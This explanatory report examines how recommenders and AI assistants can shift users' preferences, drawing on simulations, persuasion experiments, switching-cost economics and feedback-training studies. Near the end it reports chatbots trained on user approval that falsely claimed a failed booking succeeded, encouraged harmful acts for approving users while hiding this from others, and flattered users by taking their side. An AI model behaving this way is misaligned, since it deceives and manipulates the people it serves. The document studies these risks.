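Carroll and colleagues tested long-run training on simulated users because they needed to know the users' true preferences. Each user's preference was a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Users' choices were more predictable when their preferences were near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement from users whose preferences had moved there. Users also adjusted to the content they expected to see. At each step they moved toward preferences likely to bring more engagement, but balanced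 this against what they already liked.

The researchers trained one recommender to maximise only immediate engagement and another to maximise engagement over the whole run. The table shows the average total per run, valued according to three sets of preferences.

| Preferences used to value the content | Immediate engagement | Long-run engagement | Long-run engagement with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
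| Those users have at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they had at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Training on long-run reward raised engagement by 31 percent. It also pushed users' preferences far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. Judged by users' original preferences, the content they ended up choosing had slightly negative value. The recommender with the shorter horizon moved preferences in the same direction, but less. When recommendations were random, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

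The penalty in the last column makes the reward depend on all three rows. The system is rewarded equally for how much users like an item now, how much they would have liked it at the start, and how much they would have liked it after random recommendations. This reduces the return from changing someone's taste. Suppose the additional football is worth 1 unit a week by the woman's new taste but −0.4 by each of the other two. The system's return m then falls from 1 to 0.2, and the investment will probably no longer be worthwhile.

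With the penalty, engagement was 30 percent lower than under long-run training without it, and 8 percent lower than under training for immediate engagement. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company would probably notice it. The penalised system also had by far the highest sum of the three scores. Because it was trained to maximise this sum, the result shows that the training worked but doesn't establish whether users would be better off.

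The designers of a real service would not know how their users' preferences change, so Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the changes, using only what the simulated users had seen and chosen in 10,000 runs of ten steps. The network ranked the long-run systems with and without the penalty correctly, but it overestimated the score of the one without. It estimated 2.05 when the true score was −1.09, judged by the preferences users would have had with random recommendations. A company could use such a network to choose the safer of two systems and still badly underestimate how much either one changes users' preferences.

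*User Tampering* reports a similar result from a simulation. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to polarise users with its early recommendations so that it could serve them more reliably later. In both studies, the researchers wrote the rules by which users change. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting where the incentives from long-run training would affect the system's behaviour, and that real settings may differ. The simulations are good evidence that ordinary training can lead a system to invest in users' preferences when doing so raises long-run reward, but they provide very little evidence about how often that investment would raise reward with real users.

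### Which version of the user provides the reward

In 2024 Carroll and colleagues developed a general model of systems that can change the preferences by which people judge them. The standard model of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, has a set of situations, a set of actions, probabilities of moving from one situation to another, and a single reward function. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process instead has a family of reward functions R_θ, where θ stands for everything about a person that affects her judgement of an action, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The value of θ can change over time, including as a result of the system's actions.

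A click tells the system what the user wants at the moment she clicks. A recommender that learns from total clicks therefore maximises

R_θ₀ + R_θ₁ + R_θ₂ + …,

where θ₀ is the user at the start and each later step uses her preferences at that step. In the example of persuasive advertising, this corresponds to judging consumers by whatever tastes they have at the time, the only standard by which the campaign made them better off.

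Carroll and colleagues prove that this objective will favour influence under fairly weak conditions if the horizon is long enough. They consider a person who has two possible sets of preferences and cannot reverse the system's influence. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it ever could without it, the change is worthwhile over a long enough horizon, however large the initial loss of reward. In the investment rule, γ and ρ are both 1, so the return grows without limit while the initial loss stays fixed. If the preference fades or the system discounts later reward, the return is finite and a large enough initial loss can outweigh it.

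In their example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, if there is no final step and reward is discounted by a factor of γ per step, influencing him yields more total reward only if γ is above one half.

A shorter horizon makes slow methods of influence impossible to learn and gives the system less time to recover the reward it gives up when using faster ones. But it can also hide the harm that influence does later. Suppose a misleading headline earns 2 extra clicks today but loses 0.5 clicks the following week because the user trusts the service less, and this loss has a weekly retention of 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.95 a year, the lost clicks add up to about 5, so training should discourage the headline. With a discount factor of 0, training counts only the gain of 2. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A longer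 horizon can therefore make a system both protect users' trust and invest in changing their tastes.

Carey and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the number of clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, rather than for her actual clicks. Changing her opinion would then bring no extra reward. Everitt and colleagues add that the model must predict what the original user would click, excluding the effect of posts she has seen since. One way is to train the model to predict the clicks each post would get if the service offered that post alone.

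This may be difficult in practice. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that companies commonly train such models on past users' clicks. If people react differently to recommended content, the data change, and so do the model's predictions. The training data may then restore the link between influence and reward that the redesign removes.

Even a perfect model of the original user would have drawbacks. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the service first learns his preferences. A system that serves those preferences will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and will try to restore his belief if he later changes his mind. They call this reward lock-in. Rewarding a system for satisfying original preferences can also lead it to change them. In another of their examples, Derek wants to become a poet even though he would dislike the life,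 so a system that serves his original ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him in it.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight possible objectives and finds problems with all of them. Some encourage influence that people may not want, and others are so cautious that the system may have to do nothing. The most cautious accepts a policy only if every version of the person would prefer it to having no system. In one example, the two versions of a user named Bob disagree about conspiracy theories, so the only acceptable policy is never to show him any.

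### Incentives that return under short-sighted training

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that setting γ to zero doesn't always prevent a system from giving up reward now to get more later. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would increase reward, and revealed if the learning algorithm would pick up that behaviour given enough capacity and experience. Setting γ to zero leaves the incentive present but is supposed to keep it hidden.

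Their simplest test of this is an investment problem in which an agent can cooperate or defect at each step. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next step's reward by 1, so it is worthwhile only if γ is above 0.5. An agent with γ = 0 should always defect, and the standard algorithm learned to do this in nearly every case.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer training loop that compared many of these agents at regular intervals. It replaced the weakest fifth with copies of agents from the strongest fifth and made small random changes to how fast each one learned. In large populations, the agents now often cooperated, even though each still had a discount factor of zero. An agent that cooperated through an interval had a higher reward at the end of it because it benefited from its own earlier cooperation, so the outer loop copied it.

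This happened even when the outer loop compared the agents after every step. An agent that cooperates now has probably cooperated before, so cooperation and high reward tend to occur together. The same correlation can mislead a single learner with no outer loop. In three of five experiments with Q-learning, another common algorithm, an agent with γ = 0 kept cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time.

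The outer loop can be outside the software, in how a company chooses between recommenders. Suppose a company runs several recommenders for six months each, all trained only on the next click, and keeps the one with the highest engagement in the final month. If one of them happens to make users' tastes easier to serve, the company will tend to choose it. The effective discount factor then depends on how the company selects its systems as well as on the discount factor set in the training code.

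As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step. The return on an agent's investment then goes to its successor, just as a salesman who changes territory after every visit has no reason to cultivate a customer. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level without an outer loop in most cases, although some small populations still cooperated as much as 20 percent of the time.

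It did not work well in their simulation of a news service, where showing someone an article increased her interest in similar articles, and people used the service less if its top articles didn't interest them. Adding the outer loop made the recommender's predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and by more overall. At equal accuracy, the outer loop caused larger shifts when accuracy was above 60 percent and smaller ones when it was below. Tests on weak recommenders may therefore be a poor guide to what stronger ones would learn.

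The mix of users also changed, and after a few hundred steps usually only one type was left. A service can therefore seem to have changed people's tastes when it has only driven away the users whose tastes it served badly. Researchers would have to follow the same individuals, including those who leave, to tell the two apart.

### Capping the influence

Another approach is to limit the change in preferences directly. In January 2026, Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, proposed an influence budget. Let Δₜ be the distance between a person's expected preferences at time t under the system and her expected preferences at the same time under a baseline. They require

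Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T ≤ B

and also that each Δₜ stay below a cap K. The baseline may be minimal intervention, or in education it may be what a human tutor would have done. The proposal is a formal one without experiments, and it leaves B, K, the baseline and the measure of distance for others to choose.

The total budget counts lasting changes more heavily than temporary ones. Over an unlimited period, a shift of one unit with a weekly retention of 0.9 uses 10 units of the budget, because the remaining gap counts again each week. With a 20-year half-life, the shift would use about 1,500 units. This sum is the same as the one for the system's own return, without the discounting, so the budget puts the tightest limits on the changes that would be most valuable to a system that discounts future reward only slightly. But if the time limit T is one year, the longer-lasting shift uses only 51 units,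 even though most of its effect is still to come.

The cap for each step works less well as the limit on speed that Kanwal and Tran intend. Δₜ measures how far the person is from the baseline, not how far she has moved since the last step. If K is 10, a system can shift her preferences by 9 in a single day and still comply. Limiting speed would require a cap on the change in Δₜ from one step to the next.

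If regulators apply the formula to a whole population, they can also miss influence that cancels out in the average. A system that pushes half its users to the left and half to the right by the same amount may leave the average unchanged and use none of its budget. To count this influence, regulators would have to calculate the distance for each person first and then add up the results.

Finally, a company would have to measure Δₜ accurately to show that it had complied. The neural network in the simulations correctly identified the safer of two systems, but it gave a clearly harmful one a favourable score. Such scores might be good enough for choosing between systems, but they would be a weak basis for enforcing a fixed limit. Kanwal and Tran also warn that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable when a person's existing preferences are harmful, as in addiction. For example, a system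 could exceed its budget by helping someone to quit gambling.

### How a recommender differs from a firm

A firm that advertises pays for the time or space, whereas a recommender only gives up some immediate reward, and that loss can be tiny. If the woman would watch the cooking programme for 10 minutes and the football for 9.9, recommending the football loses 6 seconds of viewing. Even in the less patient case with the faster fading, this is worthwhile if it adds just over a second of viewing a week. Services with huge catalogues presumably have many such near ties, and much of their influence on tastes could come from which option they choose in these cases.

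But the recommender has to learn from noisy data that the investment works. Suppose weekly viewing varies between users with a standard deviation of 60 minutes. By the usual statistical standards, an experiment would need about 350,000 users in each of two groups to detect an increase of 24 seconds a week. To detect an increase of 0.4 seconds, enough to make a 20-year preference worth creating in the patient case, it would need about 1.3 billion per group. Following users for a year and treating each week as an independent observation would still require about 24 million per group. A learning algorithm doesn't have to pass a statistical test before it changes its behaviour, but it learns from equally noisy data. Many investments that would increase long-run reward in theory may therefore have effects too small for it to detect.

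Users also change their behaviour to influence what the system recommends, which makes that behaviour harder to interpret. In the music experiment reported in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), people with an incentive to shape their future recommendations gave more likes and dislikes and listened to songs for less time. A listener may skip a song she enjoys, giving up some pleasure now, so that the service won't play ten more like it later. If the system counts that skip as dislike, its estimates of her taste and of its own effect on her taste will be wrong.

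A system can also shift preferences when it has no incentive to do so. A firm's product can do the same, as when people grow attached to the coffee they happen to buy. Everitt and colleagues exclude such side effects from their definition, so a system can pass their test and still change every user's opinions. In simulations by Carroll and colleagues, the short-sighted recommender shifted users' preferences just by recommending what they would choose next. Krueger and colleagues argue that removing the incentive is often better than rewarding a system for keeping preferences fixed, because people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

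Experiments on real users can test parts of this process. Kanwal and Tran cite a Facebook experiment with 689,003 users, in which changing what people saw affected the emotions they expressed. This supports the first causal condition, that recommendations affect people, but the experiment measured emotions expressed in posts rather than lasting tastes.

Researchers could test the whole investment by randomly assigning people to a short-sighted or a long-run recommender for several months, then showing both groups the same varied selection of content. If the groups' choices differed at first, the recommenders had changed what people wanted or knew. How quickly the difference disappeared would give an estimate of ρ, although after a year of follow-up a half-life of 20 years would still be hard to distinguish from a permanent change.

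## AI assistants: how long their influence lasts and what keeps users

Unlike a television commercial, an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can answer a person's objections. Since 2024, several research teams have had people talk with a chatbot that tried to change their minds, then questioned them again weeks or months later. These experiments measured opinions, not tastes, but they come closest to estimating a depreciation rate for the influence of a conversation with an AI.

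### Opinions weeks and months later

The most durable effect came from conversations about conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for about eight minutes, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with the chatbot. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first study, which had about 760 believers, and by 12.3 points more in the second.

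Costello, Pennycook and Rand questioned the first group again after ten days and after two months. Between the end of the conversation and the two-month follow-up, belief changed by an estimated 0.03 points, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points. Even a loss of 2.3 points would leave 86 percent of the effect, a monthly retention rate of about 0.93.

In 2026 *Science* issued an expression of concern about the article, which it had published. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. The researchers told the journal that a corrected analysis agreed with the original in direction, significance and substantive size. Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with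 AI*, which they corrected in September 2026, covers 2,044 believers and still shows a reduction in belief of about 20 percent that lasted two months. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. Reproducing the immediate effect would not by itself confirm that it lasts.

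Political opinions reverted much faster. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had British adults discuss political issues with chatbots instructed to persuade them. In the study with a follow-up, which had 29,560 participants, 36 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, remained after one month in one set of conversations and 42 percent in another. If the effect fades by the same percentage every day, its half-life is 21 days in the first set and 24 days in the second.

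A later experiment with a longer follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI systems with ordinary people, champion debaters and professional canvassers. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 of the people they had tried to persuade on political issues rated their views again. The AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, or about 14 percent of the original effect. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's remaining effect is also uncertain, with a confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.3 points, or 3 to 26 percent of the original.

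The change in conspiracy beliefs may have lasted longer because the chatbot answered each person's own evidence. Someone who learns that a photograph is fake only has to remember it, whereas she hears new arguments about taxes every week, and these can change her view again. Neither team tested this explanation.

Two smaller studies found no fading after two weeks, but neither was precise enough to rule out the three-week half-life seen for political opinions. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), 400 people became more willing to admit that they might be wrong, and the effect was the same size 14 days later. However, the margin of error was wide enough that about half of the effect could have disappeared, and a three-week half-life predicts a loss of only about a third. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human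 moral values* (2026) reports a slightly larger effect on moral judgments after two weeks than on the day of the interaction, but it had only about 50 participants.

### Steady decay or a lasting remainder

A retention rate of 0.4 a month assumes that the effect followed a particular path between two measurements, but the measurements would be the same if 60 percent of the effect vanished overnight and the rest never faded. The table compares four paths that all leave 40 percent after one month. The last column gives the total value of the influence from the first month onward, measured in months of the original effect and discounted by a factor of 0.95 a year.

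| Path | Left after 1 month | Left after 10 months | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps 40% every month | 40% | 0.01% | 0.7 |
| Loses 60% in the first month, then nothing | 40% | 40% | 93 |
| Loses 60% in the first month, then 11% a month | 40% | 14% | 3.5 |
| 14% never fades; the rest keeps 30% a month | 40% | 14% | 33 |

An investor with only the one-month follow-up could not tell which of the first two rows was worth more, even though their values differ by a factor of more than 100.

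The 2026 follow-up is evidence against both. At a steady monthly retention rate of 0.4, an effect of 12.9 points would shrink to 0.13 points after five months, the shortest gap in that study, and 0.13 is below the bottom of the confidence interval. But the one-month and ten-month figures come from different people, who discussed different issues with different models, so the ten-month effect may have faded more slowly from the start.

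If we combine the two studies anyway, the last two rows fit equally well, but their values differ by a factor of nine. To tell them apart, researchers would have to question the same people several times, perhaps after a week, a month, three months and a year. They would also need large samples in the last rounds, because the remaining effect would be small.

One conversation is also a poor model of an assistant that someone consults every day. Suppose that each weekly conversation had the same effect and that 81 percent of the accumulated effect survived each week, which is equivalent to 0.4 a month. The accumulated effect would level off at about five times that of one conversation. The actual limit would probably be much lower, because someone who is already persuaded has less room to change their view further. The *Talk2AI* (2026) dataset could help measure this. Its participants discussed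 the same topic with the same model over four weeks, and it records how persuaded they were after each session.

### What these experiments leave unmeasured

None of these experiments measured whether a conversation changed which coffee someone buys a month later, or which assistant she prefers to use. A person can change her opinion of a policy without changing her habits. But if she buys a brand that an assistant recommends, the purchase can renew her preference for it, as it did for the people who moved between states. The brand preference could therefore have a much longer half-life than the opinion, or a shorter one if she forgets the recommendation before she reaches the shop.

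In the closest test, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional canvasser. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. When the same people faced a new donation decision about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. The AI's estimated advantage over the canvassers had dropped from 14.7 pence to 1.4 pence, but the upper end of the confidence interval was 5 pence, so up to a third of the advantage could have survived.

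The researchers had also told most of these chatbots to persuade people. An ordinary assistant that hasn't been told to promote anything might influence people much less in a single conversation, but it has many more conversations in which to do so.

### What a user loses by leaving

Even if an assistant has little influence on people's tastes, they may stay with it because switching takes work and can mean losing something they value. After a year, the assistant may have stored details about a user's job, her projects and how she likes things explained. She has learned which requests it handles well. If it has access to her email and files, she would have to connect a new assistant to them. She may also have grown fond of it, especially if she talks to it for company.

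Once a user has learned to use two assistants, the cost of learning no longer ties her to either. But stored memory grows with use, so the assistant she uses less falls further behind. Attachment may also grow with use, and she cannot export it to a competitor.

In early 2026 the companies began to make it easier to move memory between assistants. Shrivastava (2026), in *Gemini now lets you import memory, chats from ChatGPT, Claude*, reports that Google introduced its import tools in March, weeks after Anthropic had made it easier to switch to Claude. A user copies a prompt from Gemini into her old assistant, which summarizes the information it has about her, and she pastes the summary into Gemini. She can also export her past conversations from ChatGPT or Claude and upload them as a file. In July, Shanklin (2026), in *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information*,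 described the move to Claude as simple for people who know where to look. Google's *ICYMI* (2026) was still promoting the transfer of chat histories to Gemini in November.

An import tool lowers the cost of switching from a rival. A company therefore has good reason to offer one even if it would prefer to keep its own users locked in, and if every company does, switching costs fall for all users. Other features can raise those costs again. With the user's permission, Gemini combines imported conversations with data from Gmail, Photos and Search, and a rival may find it harder to reproduce those connections than to copy a summary.

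PhoneArena's *Google Gemini's new tool threatens to pull users away from ChatGPT* calls the old obstacle to switching "memory lock-in" and claims, without giving figures, that it kept most people with the assistant they had. It also warns that imported memories will not translate perfectly, because each assistant uses them differently. A toll-free number, by contrast, reached the same business whichever carrier handled the call. The fall in prices that Viard found after those numbers became portable is therefore a doubtful guide to what memory import will do.

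Importing memories into a new assistant also leaves the originals in the old one. A user can try Gemini for a week and return to ChatGPT without losing anything, which should make people more willing to experiment. The number of people who import their memories would then overstate the number who have switched. A better measure would be how each person divides their requests among assistants over several months.

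Memory can be valuable to a company even if the user never becomes loyal. MediaPost's *Google Lets Users 'Import Memories' Into Gemini* (2026) predicted that the imports would have "a substantial impact for advertisers." A company that sells advertising could earn revenue from a detailed profile as soon as the user imports it, whereas loyalty takes time to build. Advertising can also conflict with loyalty. An assistant that recommends a sponsor's shoes builds goodwill for the sponsor, but may lose some of its own if the user begins to doubt its advice.

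### Pricing a subscription

The free-entry model of switching costs gives the amount that competing firms invest in each new customer as φγs. To apply it to an assistant, suppose that serving a subscriber costs 15 dollars a month and that leaving would cost her the equivalent of 30 dollars. Suppose also that the chance that she still wants an assistant next month is 95 percent and that the monthly discount factor is 0.99. All four numbers are assumptions. The company then invests

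φγs = 0.95 × 0.99 × 30 = 28.2 dollars

in each new subscriber. This exceeds the cost of serving her for a month, so the company would have to pay her 13.2 dollars to join. It may decide to go no lower than a free month.

| Assumed cost of leaving | First month | Later months |
|---|---|---|
| 30 dollars, and companies can pay people to join | −13.2 | 16.8 |
| 30 dollars, and the price cannot fall below zero | 0 | 30 |
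| 10 dollars | 5.6 | 15.6 |

In the second row, a subscriber's best alternative is a free month elsewhere. Leaving would cost her 30 dollars, so her current supplier can charge 30. It earns 15 dollars in each later month she stays. Those earnings are worth 237 dollars when she joins, so after paying for the free month, the supplier could spend up to 222 dollars on marketing to win her.

If memory import reduces the cost of leaving to 10 dollars, the free month disappears and the later price falls by almost half. New subscribers could complain that the introductory offer has got worse, even though they will pay less in total if they stay for more than a month.

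The model assumes that the assistants are equally good and that every user has the same switching cost. A clearly better new AI model can attract users despite the cost of leaving, and a company that expects to be overtaken within months should invest less in each customer. Some users of a free tier may never pay, so a company might offer it to sell advertising or to let people judge the product's quality.

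An AI company's losses don't prove that it is buying customers. Suppose a company has a million subscribers who each pay 20 dollars a month and cost 15 to serve. It earns 5 million dollars a month from them. If it also spends 50 million a month on research and on the computing needed to train new models, it loses 45 million, although every subscriber is profitable. That spending would be the same at a price of 18 or 25, so we can't tell from it whether 20 is a penetration price.

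Penetration pricing does not have to involve a loss. To identify it, an economist would need to know what one more subscriber costs and how many subscribers would leave if the price went up. Discounts limited to new subscribers would be suggestive evidence. A price increase after the assistant had stored more memory of its users would be too, if costs and quality had not changed.

### The company and the model as investors

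An AI assistant's model and the company that sells it can have different incentives. The company sets prices, decides whether to store memories and collects subscriptions for as long as customers stay. The model's training reward may cover only the next few seconds of a user's behaviour, and after training ends, a model with fixed parameters gets no further reward when a customer renews. So a company can invest heavily in keeping its users even if its model's only incentive is to please them now.

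*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chatbots to be more engaging on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from paid annotators' judgments of which reply was better. The team also trained models to predict users' reactions, but found only two of these predictions reliable enough for choosing training examples: whether the user would give a thumbs-up, and whether she would continue the conversation within ten minutes.

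Meta tested its chatbots over a longer period than the ten minutes covered by its training signals, comparing each new version with the old one for seven days. Seven of the eight versions it deployed increased engagement, with gains of up to 8.8 percent in how widely people used the chatbots and 19.4 percent in how deeply. Like the outer training loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, a week-long test can reward influence that increases engagement only after those ten minutes. But people also return to a chatbot because they enjoy talking to it more, and Nie and colleagues did not test whether the new versions had changed what users wanted.

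### What models learn from user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on approval from simulated users. The chatbot learned to claim it had booked a ticket when the booking system had failed, because users who could not see the error gave it better ratings. In simulated therapy conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft if the user would approve. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded such replies, the model learned to recognise those users and behave well with everyone else, so an average over all users could easily miss the problem.

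One simulation by Williams and colleagues comes close to an investment. A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If she does it, the simulation gives her a good experience, and she may then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made her more likely to go ahead. It influenced her early to gain approval later, but Williams and colleagues did not show that it accepted a lower rating for the first reply to get a higher one afterwards. They also acknowledge that the setup is unrealistic.

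These conversations lasted only one or two steps. In exploratory runs of up to ten steps, training was unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. Williams and colleagues suspect that their training method was too weak for longer horizons, so the null result gives little reassurance that better methods would not increase harmful behaviour. It also provides no evidence that long-run influence is worthwhile.

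Influence can also spread to people who do not want it. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) examines models trained to be empathetic, with user satisfaction as the reward. The trained models could still distinguish users who were at fault in a dispute from those who were not, but they took a user's side with less reason, even when the user had explicitly asked for the opposite. Taking a user's side presumably satisfies them immediately, so a model can learn to do it without giving up any reward.

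According to *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), training an assistant for immediate satisfaction can erode users' trust over time and promote dependence. The company might lose subscribers who stop trusting the assistant and keep those who come to depend on it. The paper proposes predicting several user behaviours over different time horizons and letting designers reward some and penalise others. A designer could use this to discourage flattery that drives people away, or to reward return visits. Rewarding return visits would give the model some of the company's incentive to keep users.

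None of these training studies shows that a language model gave up present reward to influence what a user would want later. Researchers could look for this by adapting the randomised test for recommenders, training one copy of a model on satisfaction with each reply and another on satisfaction over several months. If the second copy gave up present reward, its users would rate it lower at first and higher later. An assistant that corrects people's mistakes could innocently produce the same pattern, since it might annoy them in the first week and earn their trust by the tenth. To test whether users' wants had changed, the researchers would also have to move both groups to the same new assistant and compare what they asked for.
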